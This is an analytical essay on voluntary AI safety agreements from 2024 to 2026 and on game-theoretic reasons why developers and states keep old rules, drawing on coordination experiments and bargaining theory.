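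### What became of the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies from several continents, including Zhipu AI of China, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which South Korea and Britain hosted. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

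The companies expected their methods to change as the science developed, and they promised to explain any changes publicly. Each company can therefore revise its own approach, but there is no procedure for revising the common text, and no one is responsible for deciding whether a company's new approach still satisfies it. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, for example, it published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. But it is debatable whether its new policy still satisfies the promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks, especially since each company defines "intolerable" for itself.

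Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had frameworks by the Paris summit, but some other companies missed the deadline. By then the governments had moved on to other subjects. The summit's declaration, which appears in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, praises the earlier summits for their work on safety but only notes the voluntary commitments.

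China signed that declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Many observers thought the US objected partly to language about diversity and inclusion. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety.

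The Paris summit left the Seoul commitments in place but did not update them. Their main idea survived in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have a safety framework. The common text depended on later summits to maintain it, and the next host had other priorities.

### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outsider will also assess it, and a committee of the company's board will oversee all three layers.

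President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord's text mentions that turning its steps into law over time may make sense, but sets no condition or date for doing so. The companies promise to carry out the steps whether or not the law requires it.

The signatories also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, which is the nearest thing the accord is known to have to a revision procedure. On 3 December, officials and representatives of all six companies met and set dates. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form its internal team by 31 December 2026. By the same day, the companies are to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for their technical controls, according to a longer quotation from the White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies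 to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet.)

The White House used firmer language for some deadlines than others. CNA reports that the companies "committed to" the January deadline for minimum standards but "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

The dates make it easier to see when a company is late, but they don't settle how strict the standards should be or whether all six companies have to agree on them. Requiring unanimous agreement would give the most influence to the company that wants the weakest standard, because the others would need its consent. Without that requirement, a company that loses the argument could leave. The White House has not announced a date for reviewing the standards after January, so the first version could last a long time even if nobody is satisfied with it.

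Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American lab had accepted several layers of audits and reviews. The computer engineer Shri Narayanan sees it as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told WBOI that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Both sides have a point about revision, because seven parties can improve or weaken a voluntary text in one afternoon without waiting for Congress.

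### The Paris Call and who did not sign it

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has more kinds of signatory than the accord. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, together with four civil-society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

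The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers also agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have a way to shut the models down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. These might help people like the former colleagues of a dismissed OpenAI employee, who he said were afraid to speak to outsiders.

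Much of this agreement is a plan to write rules later. The signatories have not yet decided what the common framework requires, nor have they named anyone to decide it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement includes neither a timetable nor penalties.

New parties can join the Call at any time, but they have to accept the text as it stands or persuade the existing signatories to reopen it. That could become a problem, because the most important parties still have not joined. BetaKit notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China are all missing.

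Some who took part in the meeting didn't sign either. The German news agency dpa-AFX reports in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* that the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but it doesn't list their countries as signatories. It found no EU officials on the list of participants, although the EU makes many of the rules for its member states. Countries that don't sign may still support cooperation. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

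Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord. Both texts require some form of outside evaluation, and the groups behind them could easily develop different standards for it. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have to meet both sets of standards or ask the two groups to align their rules. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would only have to deal with the White House group.

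### The United States and China

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. Both governments announced the channel (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

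The United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents but left most of the details for later. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date, and that it remains unclear which incidents justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

These details may be hard to settle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution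 expects a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a database without damaging anything would meet Triolo's criterion but not Chan's.

By November, Bessent was saying the dialogue existed. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the incident channel. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal round by the end of the month.

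Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting contains no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two accounts don't contradict each other, but treating the military understanding as a settled rule is risky because its details come only from the US side.

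In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that the technology's harmful elements need careful management. His administration is evidently willing to make voluntary agreements with American companies and limited ones with China. Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions.

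Xi wants China and the United States to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, but he has not publicly committed China to a particular limit or to inspections.

Each position suits the country that holds it, since a common limit holds back the leader more than the follower. Both governments may still be sincere, but their payoffs are less equal than those of developers A and B in the example. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the competition makes cooperation harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He suspects that September's modest results are already near the most the relationship allows. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

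Both governments must consent to any change to the arrangement, and so far changes have come from meetings between their leaders. The next meeting was due in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Leaders who meet often can respond quickly to new evidence, but they can also stop discussing the subject when relations get worse. Triolo thinks the incident channel could be useful even in tense periods if both sides trust it to protect sensitive information.

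### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to reach an agreement on AI. At the United Nations in September, he promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

On 30 November, Burnham gave more detail on his principles, which include human control, transparency and independent verification of AI development. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* reports that he hopes for a compact at the summit in November 2027 but admitted that the world can't wait until then to act.

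The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a compact. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising an analysis by Politico, reports that Britain would need both countries' approval, and quotes a person familiar with the government's discussions who favours something close to a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could go ahead without the governments that object, but if the United States and China stayed out, it would lack the governments with the most power over the leading developers.

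Politico expects Britain to avoid any substantive move in Miami and start private talks instead, but The National reports that Burnham will outline his ideas there. He could do both by presenting the principles without asking anyone to sign them. There is no draft compact yet, so Britain can still decide whether later changes would need every government's consent. That requirement would give each government the same veto over revisions that it has over the original text.

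## Why do parties keep an old rule when a better one is available?

An old rule can survive even if every party would prefer the new one, because no party wants to change alone. In the monitored game of developers A and B, each gets 6 if both slow, 4 if it carries on under the old rule, and 0 if it slows alone.

Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability *p*. A's expected payoff from slowing is 6*p*, while carrying on gives it 4 whatever B does. A should therefore slow only if *p* is more than 2/3.

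B faces the same calculation, and each developer knows that the other does. So A might refuse to slow down because it expects B to worry about what A will do, even though neither objects to the new rule. Economists call this doubt about what others will do strategic uncertainty.

The required probability of 2/3 is the loss from switching alone (4 − 0) divided by the difference between the payoffs from switching together and switching alone (6 − 0). It would fall to 1/2 if the payoff from mutual slowing were 8 instead of 6, or if a developer that slowed alone got 2 instead of 0, perhaps because a government compensated it.

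A weaker monitoring tool has the opposite effect. If a cheater got 5 instead of 4, mutual slowing would still be an equilibrium, since each party gets 6 when both slow. But A would get 5 by carrying on if B slowed and 4 if B didn't, so A would need to be at least 80 percent sure that B would slow before doing so itself. A tool that is just strong enough to sustain the new rule may therefore be too weak to get the parties to adopt it.

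### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of choosing between equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One is to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every party a higher payoff than the other does. Mutual slowing is payoff-dominant here because it gives each party 6 rather than 4.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one to play when a party is unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, it is the equilibrium whose choice does better against an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice. Against such an opponent, slowing yields 3 on average and carrying on yields 4, so the old rule is risk-dominant.

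Multiplying the two parties' losses from departing alone gives the same answer. Each would lose 4 under the old rule, for a product of 16, and 2 under the new rule, for a product of 4. The larger product means that the old rule is more firmly held in place, even though it benefits the parties less.

Crawford (1991) explains in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that Harsanyi and Selten's theory normally gives priority to payoff dominance when the two criteria disagree. Under that theory, perfectly rational developers would both slow down. This works if each is confident that the other accepts the same theory, but A and B lack that confidence. Crawford finds payoff dominance an obviously correct principle but doubts that players in a large group will follow it, since each must believe that it is obvious enough to everyone else.

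### Focal points and the long run

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Another place or time would have worked just as well if both people had chosen it. Grand Central and noon were focal points, meaning choices that stand out to everyone and that everyone expects to stand out to others.

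Focal points depend on a shared background. Someone who had never heard of Grand Central would probably have gone somewhere else. The old rule is an obvious focal point for A and B because they already follow it. A well-publicised new rule could compete with it, especially if the new rule came with a starting date. A new rule would be less likely to stand out if five drafts were circulating.

Goeree and Holt divide theories of equilibrium selection into static ones, such as payoff and risk dominance, and dynamic ones, in which players adjust their behaviour over time. Two especially well-known dynamic theories, both from 1993, are H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob. In both, players usually choose whatever does best against the behaviour they have seen, but occasionally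 make a mistake or try something else. If these departures are rare enough, players in games like this one spend nearly all their time in the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

Parties keep an old rule because abandoning it takes more simultaneous mistakes than abandoning the better one. Suppose twelve developers each deal with all the others and get the average of the payoffs in A and B's game. If everyone follows the old rule, about eight must slow by mistake before the rest do better by joining them. If everyone follows the new rule, about four must break it by mistake before the rest give it up. When each developer makes a mistake one time in ten, the chance that four particular developers do so at once is 1 in 10,000, and the chance for eight is 1 in 100 million.

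On this account the new rule would eventually collapse even if everyone had adopted it. But the result holds only if players react to past behaviour without looking ahead, and if their mistakes are independent and about equally likely under either rule. If developers tried out slowing one time in ten but lapsed from the new rule only one time in a thousand, the new rule would be the more stable of the two. Change also takes a very long time when it requires several rare mistakes at once. A handful of companies that employ lawyers and forecasters, in an industry that changes every few months, don't fit these models well. The method of counting how many parties would have to move before the others followed is still useful.

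### Moving first

A and B can choose one after the other. If A slows in public and can't go back, B gets 6 by slowing and 4 by carrying on, so it slows too. A can foresee this and go first. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, 1985) similarly concludes that firms don't get stuck with an inferior technical standard if they have the same preferences and know it.

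Farrell and Saloner found that firms can get stuck with an old standard when they are unsure of each other's preferences. Two firms may both favour a new standard, but not strongly enough to switch first without knowing that the other will follow, so each waits and the old standard stays. Talking to each other solves the problem if both are mildly in favour, but can make it worse if their preferences differ, because a firm that wants to keep the old standard can discourage the other from switching.

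A developer risks less by going first if it can reverse its decision. Suppose A and B's payoffs accumulate evenly over ten months. A slows for the first month and gets nothing. If B joins from the second month, A gets 0.6 a month for the remaining nine months, or 5.4 in total. If B doesn't join, A returns to the old rule and gets 0.4 a month, or 3.6 in total. If A never slows, it gets 4, so a trial month is worthwhile if the probability that B joins is at least 2/9, or about 22 percent.

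This is a good argument for short unilateral pauses, but it assumes that a developer loses only a month's payoff from a month's delay. The risk would be greater if B used the month to take customers that A never got back. Going first also yields a lower payoff than going second. B, which carried on during the first month, would get 5.8. Each developer would therefore like the other to start, and both may wait a long time. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* describes the same difficulty in social life, where early movers often lose out even if everyone has reason to change.

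Switching rules can also get harder with time. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises Brian Arthur's theory of technological lock-in, in which a widely used product can be worth more to the next buyer than a better rival because people have learned to use it, other users make it more valuable, and mass production makes it cheaper. Safety rules can become entrenched in a similar way. If companies train staff, hire auditors and build tests around an old rule, a new one has to be enough of an improvement to justify redoing that work. Arthur's theory is about products that become more valuable as more people use them, so it fits common testing standards better than limits on the speed of development.

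### Experiments on the weakest link

The game that A and B play is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a rabbit alone. In the best-known experiment on a larger version, students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*). Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

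If everyone chose effort level 7, each player earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Every effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and everyone was best off at 7. The group played up to ten rounds and learned the lowest effort chosen after each round.

The students started with widely different choices, but by the tenth round 72 percent chose 1, and the lowest effort was 1 in all seven sessions. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never leave a student worse off, 84 percent chose 7 immediately and 96 percent chose it by the fifth round. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84 percent were back at 1. The students evidently understood how to earn the most money but stopped trying when it became risky.

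Results were very different in pairs with the same payoffs. When the same two people stayed together, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, there was no clear trend. A player in a fixed pair has a reason to accept a loss in one round because the partner may respond in the next.

Coordinating on the better option is much harder in a larger group. Choosing 7 instead of 1 makes sense only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all the others choose 7. A player with one partner needs to be 50 percent sure of that person, but a player with 15 others who decide independently must be more than 95 percent sure of each. In a similar ten-round game, Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six.

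The fixed pairs are probably the closest match to two leading developers or two major powers, which deal with each other repeatedly. Switching is harder for the six companies in the White House Accord if one holdout can spoil the new rule for the rest. With A and B's payoffs, each company would need a 2/3 chance that all five others would switch, so it would have to be about 92 percent sure of each.

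Whether one holdout would spoil it depends on the rule. A single reckless developer might cause a disaster that the other five had slowed down to avoid. But if the aim is to make incident reports comparable, five companies can do most of that without the sixth. The same experimenters also ran games in which pay depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice did little damage. According to Crawford, nearly all of those groups settled at their first-round median instead of falling to the bottom. A rule that can tolerate a few holdouts may therefore stay as strict or as lax as it was at the start.

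The players were all students who risked a few dollars and couldn't talk to each other. Developers and states can negotiate, which should help, but they have far more to lose from misplaced trust and can't always see what the others have chosen. The percentages don't carry over to AI, but the effect of group size seems likely to, since it follows from both the arithmetic and the experiments.

### Raising the reward

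If the old rule survives because switching is too risky, a larger reward for switching together should help. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) tested this with groups of four students playing employees of a firm. Each employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. They earned 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they chose, plus a bonus for each hour chosen by the group member who chose the fewest.

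The bonus was 6 points for the first ten rounds. An employee who went from 0 to 10 hours would lose 50 points if anybody else stayed at 0, and would gain 10 if everybody went to 10. To break even on average, the employee had to be about 94 percent sure that each of the three others would do the same. As the experimenters intended, most groups got stuck at low effort, and the lowest effort in the group was zero in 71 percent of the observations.

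The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in different groups. An employee needed to be about 85 percent sure of each colleague at a bonus of 8, but only about 71 percent sure at 14. (The 2004 working paper gives 76 percent for the bonus of 14, but this doesn't follow from its payoffs.) If the size of the reward were what mattered, the bonus of 14 should have worked much better than the bonus of 8.

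Small increases in the bonus improved coordination as much as large ones. Groups that had reached a higher level of coordination mostly stayed there after the bonus came down again. Coordination did not improve when the experimenters only stopped the game and announced the same bonus of 6. Waiting another ten rounds before raising the bonus made the increase less effective, but not useless.

Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal. Everyone heard the announcement at the same time and knew that the others had too. Almost all the employees then raised their effort at least a little, and when enough of them raised it a lot, the others usually followed. They also mention a real company, Continental Airlines, which in the 1990s began paying all its employees a bonus when flights arrived on time. Because a delay in one group's work held up the others, the employees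 needed some assurance that their colleagues would try harder too.

A government could give AI developers a similar signal, for example by offering every company that adopted a new rule the same advantage in public contracts from the same day. The experiment suggests that the offer might not have to be large or permanent. But Brandts and Cooper's employees had identical payoffs, and after each round they saw how much effort every member of the group had made. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that groups were much less likely to recover if they saw only the lowest effort. Developers usually know less about each other than the employees in the experiment did, so without monitoring, a temporary reward could have a much weaker effect.

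### Norms that outlive their usefulness

The students in these experiments faced the same choice throughout, whereas an AI rule may be good when the parties adopt it and become bad later. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reproduced this change in an experiment with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members.

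In each round, the computer paired the students at random and each student chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm in every group that the working paper plots. Then the students' payoffs changed, one student at a time, until all of them would have earned more from green. But paired students who chose different colours both received a penalty. The penalty was larger for a student whose choice was rare in the group, so the first students to choose green faced the largest penalties.

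The tipping threshold is the share of a group that must have switched before the others gain by switching too, even if they don't expect to influence anyone. In this experiment it equals 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*, where *b* is the benefit of the preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty. A benefit of 14 and a penalty of 100 would give a threshold of 43 percent. The researchers predicted that groups would switch when the threshold was below about 35 percent and stay with blue when it was higher. This prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the four conditions that varied the threshold (the first four in the table).

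| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on the preferred colour | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest to switch | 43% | 3 of 6 |
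| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The baseline result conflicts with both of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria. Once everyone's payoffs had changed, a group earned more if everyone chose green than if everyone chose blue. With a threshold of 43 percent, green also paid each player more than blue if only half of the others chose it. Green was therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but all six groups stayed with blue. Their history seems to have been enough to keep them there. A and B have a threshold of 67 percent, so their old rule should be even harder to leave.

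When the students controlled the penalties, they set them too high and raised them over time, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Students who had just lost money from a mismatch were especially likely to raise them. Developers might make the same mistake if they criticised or punished every departure from an old testing rule, even a move to a stricter one.

The poll worked best of the measures that left the threshold at 43 percent. It was non-binding and took place in round 14, when most students were likely to prefer green. Andreoni and colleagues think it helped because it changed everyone's expectations at the same time. Faster feedback had no such effect. In most groups it discouraged students from trying green, because they quickly saw that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue. Rewarding the first students to switch produced more pioneers, but only half of the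 groups followed them. In all conditions, most pioneers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

For AI developers, the poll suggests asking all the companies publicly, and at the same time, whether they would prefer a new rule. The statement "Pacing the Frontier" did something like this for employees, but an employee's signature doesn't show what the company would do. The comparison is limited because Andreoni's students knew that everyone's payoffs would eventually favour green, while a developer may honestly doubt that its rivals would gain from a new rule. There were also only six groups in each condition, so small differences in the table mean little, although the gap between none and five is hard to attribute to chance.

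### Conventions among language models

Companies may eventually let AI agents handle some of their coordination with rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that such agents could fail to cooperate even when they have the same goal, for example because their strategies are incompatible.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) provides some evidence on how language models settle on conventions. Its experiments used groups of 24 copies of one model. In each round, two randomly chosen copies each picked a name from a list of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could remember its last five meetings, and the instructions didn't mention a larger group.

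All the groups nevertheless settled on a shared name, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Some names won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference before the first meeting, so testing a single copy would not have revealed which name the group would favour.

The researchers then added copies that always used a different name, to see how many it took to overturn the convention. The share needed ranged from 2 percent of the population with one version of Llama to 67 percent with an older one, and it also varied by name. Populations of another version of Llama switched away from their weaker convention without any such copies. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the committed minority had to be about 25 percent of the group.

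We can infer little from this experiment about today's companies or governments. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and every group consisted of copies of a single model. Neither name was better than the other, so the experiment is about how a convention persists rather than how a group leaves a worse one for a better one. If developers did delegate coordination to agents, the range from 2 to 67 percent would be a reason to test those particular agents together before relying on them, because a result for one model might not hold for another.

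### Making acceptance conditional

The parties can remove most of the risk of switching alone with conditional commencement, under which a new rule binds no one until a stated set of parties has accepted it. A and B could each sign a text that requires slower development and use of the monitoring tool but takes effect only when both have signed. If only A signs, the old rule stays in force and A gets 4 instead of 0.

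| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **A accepts** | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B refuses, A gets 4 either way. If B accepts, A gets 6 by accepting and 4 by refusing. A therefore does better on average by accepting if there is any chance that B will accept, and no longer has to be 2/3 sure of it.

Mutual refusal is still technically an equilibrium, because neither developer could gain by signing alone, but neither would lose by it. The students in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment faced a comparable situation when effort cost nothing, and nearly all of them chose the highest level. This is encouraging evidence, though signing an international agreement is more complicated than choosing a number.

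If two developers each promise to slow down only after the other has, both will wait. Conditional commencement avoids this because both sign a shared text that binds them at the same moment, once a starting condition is met. It is also easier to check whether a rival has signed than whether it has slowed down.

The condition must require enough parties to accept for the new rule to be worthwhile. Suppose six developers are considering it, and each gets 4 under the old rule. Under the new rule, each developer that slows gets 3 if four of them slow, 5 if five do, and 6 if all six do. If the new rule starts after four acceptances, accepting is risky again, because the four could be left with 3 each. If it starts only after five, no developer that accepts can end up with less than 4.

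Requiring all six companies to sign would be just as safe, but any one of them could then block the rule. Requiring only five removes that veto, but each company may then hope to be the one that stays out. If the outsider could get a payoff of 7 by taking customers from the others, all six might hold back and wait for five others to sign. Penalties for staying out and benefits reserved for members could both reduce this temptation.

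### What conditional commencement leaves unsolved

The payoffs in the table don't include any loss from signing itself. A company may have to prepare for the new rule, reveal something about its plans or annoy its investors before it knows what the others will do. If signing lowers A's payoff by 0.1 whatever happens, A needs at least a 5 percent chance that B will sign to make signing worthwhile, because 5 percent of the gain of 2 is 0.1. If the loss is 1, A needs at least a 50 percent chance. The parties can keep these losses small by postponing expensive preparations until the condition is met.

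A signature also doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep the rule. Once the rule starts, A and B are back in the monitored game, and each still has to believe that the other will slow. Signing should make this easier to believe, because a developer that secretly plans to carry on gets 4 in that game whether or not its rival slows, so it gains nothing by tricking the rival with a false signature.

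With weaker monitoring, signatures are less convincing. If a cheater gets 5, a developer that plans to carry on would prefer its rival to slow down, so it has a reason to sign in bad faith. Without monitoring, a cheater gets 7, and both developers have a reason to cheat whatever they sign. A sensible starting condition would therefore include working monitoring as well as signatures. This protects the parties only at the start, so they would need another remedy if the monitoring later failed.

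The parties may also want different new rules. A might prefer a limit on computing power while B prefers stricter tests before release. Each would take the other's proposal over the old rule, but could still refuse to sign in the hope of getting its own version. Conditional commencement makes it safe to accept a given text but doesn't help the parties choose one.

Finally, some parties keep an old rule because they prefer it. Meta and Nvidia opposed the plan for an AI standards body with federal oversight, apparently not because they doubted that others would join. A leading developer that gets 7 from the old rule and expects 6 from the new one will refuse to switch however the new rule is drafted. To outsiders, it can look just like a developer that would switch if it were sure others would too. Offering conditional commencement helps to tell the two apart, because a company that only feared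 moving alone would then have little reason to refuse.

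## If several new rules would be better, which should be chosen?

Developers A and B may both want to replace the old rule but prefer different replacements. Suppose each gets a payoff of 4 under the old rule. Stricter tests before release would give each of them 6, while a limit on computing power would give A 8 and B 5, perhaps because A's algorithms are more efficient. If each holds out for the rule it prefers, both stay at 4. If only one replacement had been available, neither would have had a reason to hold out, so an extra option can hurt everyone even though nobody has to use it.

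### Bargaining along the Pareto frontier

Both replacements lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no party can gain unless another loses. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that disputes over which point on the frontier to choose explain much of the history of international communications rules. He found that the outcomes of these disputes depended mainly on the states' interests and relative power. Other scholars had concentrated on cases in which states needed better knowledge or institutions to escape an outcome that was bad for all of them.

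States made joint rules for telecommunications and the radio spectrum because no state could decide alone who got what. Two stations on the same frequency, for example, interfere with each other. These rules still changed when national power changed. States made no joint rules for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), where power was unequal and they disagreed about basic principles. Remote sensing also does not require cooperation, since a country can photograph its neighbour from orbit without the neighbour's help.

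No developer or state can bring about a joint slowdown in AI alone, just as no state can keep the radio spectrum free of interference alone. If Krasner's account of the spectrum also applies to AI, the parties will probably agree on some rule, but its terms will favour whoever would lose least without one. Better monitoring would make more arrangements possible, but the parties would still have to choose among them.

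### Three ways to divide the gains

Krasner describes how states settle such disputes. Bargaining theory, which began with a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, offers principles for how they might settle them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains the basic model. It consists of all the payoffs the parties could reach by agreement and their payoffs under the default. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can bring about the default by refusing. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for every bargaining problem of this kind. One can read it as a prediction about negotiators or as advice from an arbitrator.

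Three solutions are especially important here:

- Under the **Nash solution**, the parties choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains over the default.
- Under the **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution**, each party gets the same fraction of its best possible gain, meaning the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than the default. The fraction is as large as possible.
- Under the **egalitarian solution**, the parties gain equally, and as much as possible.

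Compared with the old rule, the computing limit gives A a gain of 4 and B a gain of 1, while the testing rule gives each a gain of 2. The egalitarian solution is the testing rule, because the gains are equal. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend tossing a coin between the two rules, or finding a compromise worth as much to each developer. On average, the coin toss gives A a gain of 3 and B a gain of 1.5. The Nash solution favours it because the product of the gains is 4.5, compared with 4 for either rule alone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution favours it because each developer gets the same share, three quarters, of its best possible gain. The utilitarian principle of maximising the total gain favours the computing limit (5 against 4), so each of the three outcomes is supported by a respectable principle.

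Under the Nash solution, a party does better when its opponent is more afraid of risking a breakdown, which may seem unfair in safety negotiations. Kıbrıs illustrates this with talks between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. If the EU's payoff is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate becomes more averse to risk, so that its payoff is the square root of *t*, the tariff falls to 1/3, which benefits the EU. This is plausible as a prediction, but as a principle for choosing AI rules it could reward the developer that worries least about an uncontrolled race.

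### When more options leave one party worse off

Suppose A and B have not yet agreed on anything and both get 0 by default. They can reach any pair of payoffs, with A's listed first, in the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). All three solutions give (0.75, 0.75).

Now a new cooperative option enlarges the shape without removing any earlier possibility, and the corners become (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Along the new upper edge, if A gets *a*, B can get up to 1 − 0.3*a*. The product *a*(1 − 0.3*a*) rises until *a* reaches 1, the most A can get. The Nash solution therefore moves to (1, 0.7), where the product is 0.70 instead of 0.5625. A gains 0.25 and B loses 0.05.

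Under the other two solutions, both parties gain. Each can gain at most 1, so giving each the same fraction of its best possible gain also gives them equal gains. Setting *a* equal to 1 − 0.3*a* gives about 0.77 for each.

B loses under the Nash solution because A gains 1 for every 0.3 that B gives up along the new edge, and this trade raises the product that the solution maximizes. Yet B's opportunities have improved, since when A gets 0.75, for example, B could now have 0.775. Kalai and Smorodinsky noticed in 1975 that a party can lose under the Nash solution even when its opportunities improve, as *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* recounts.

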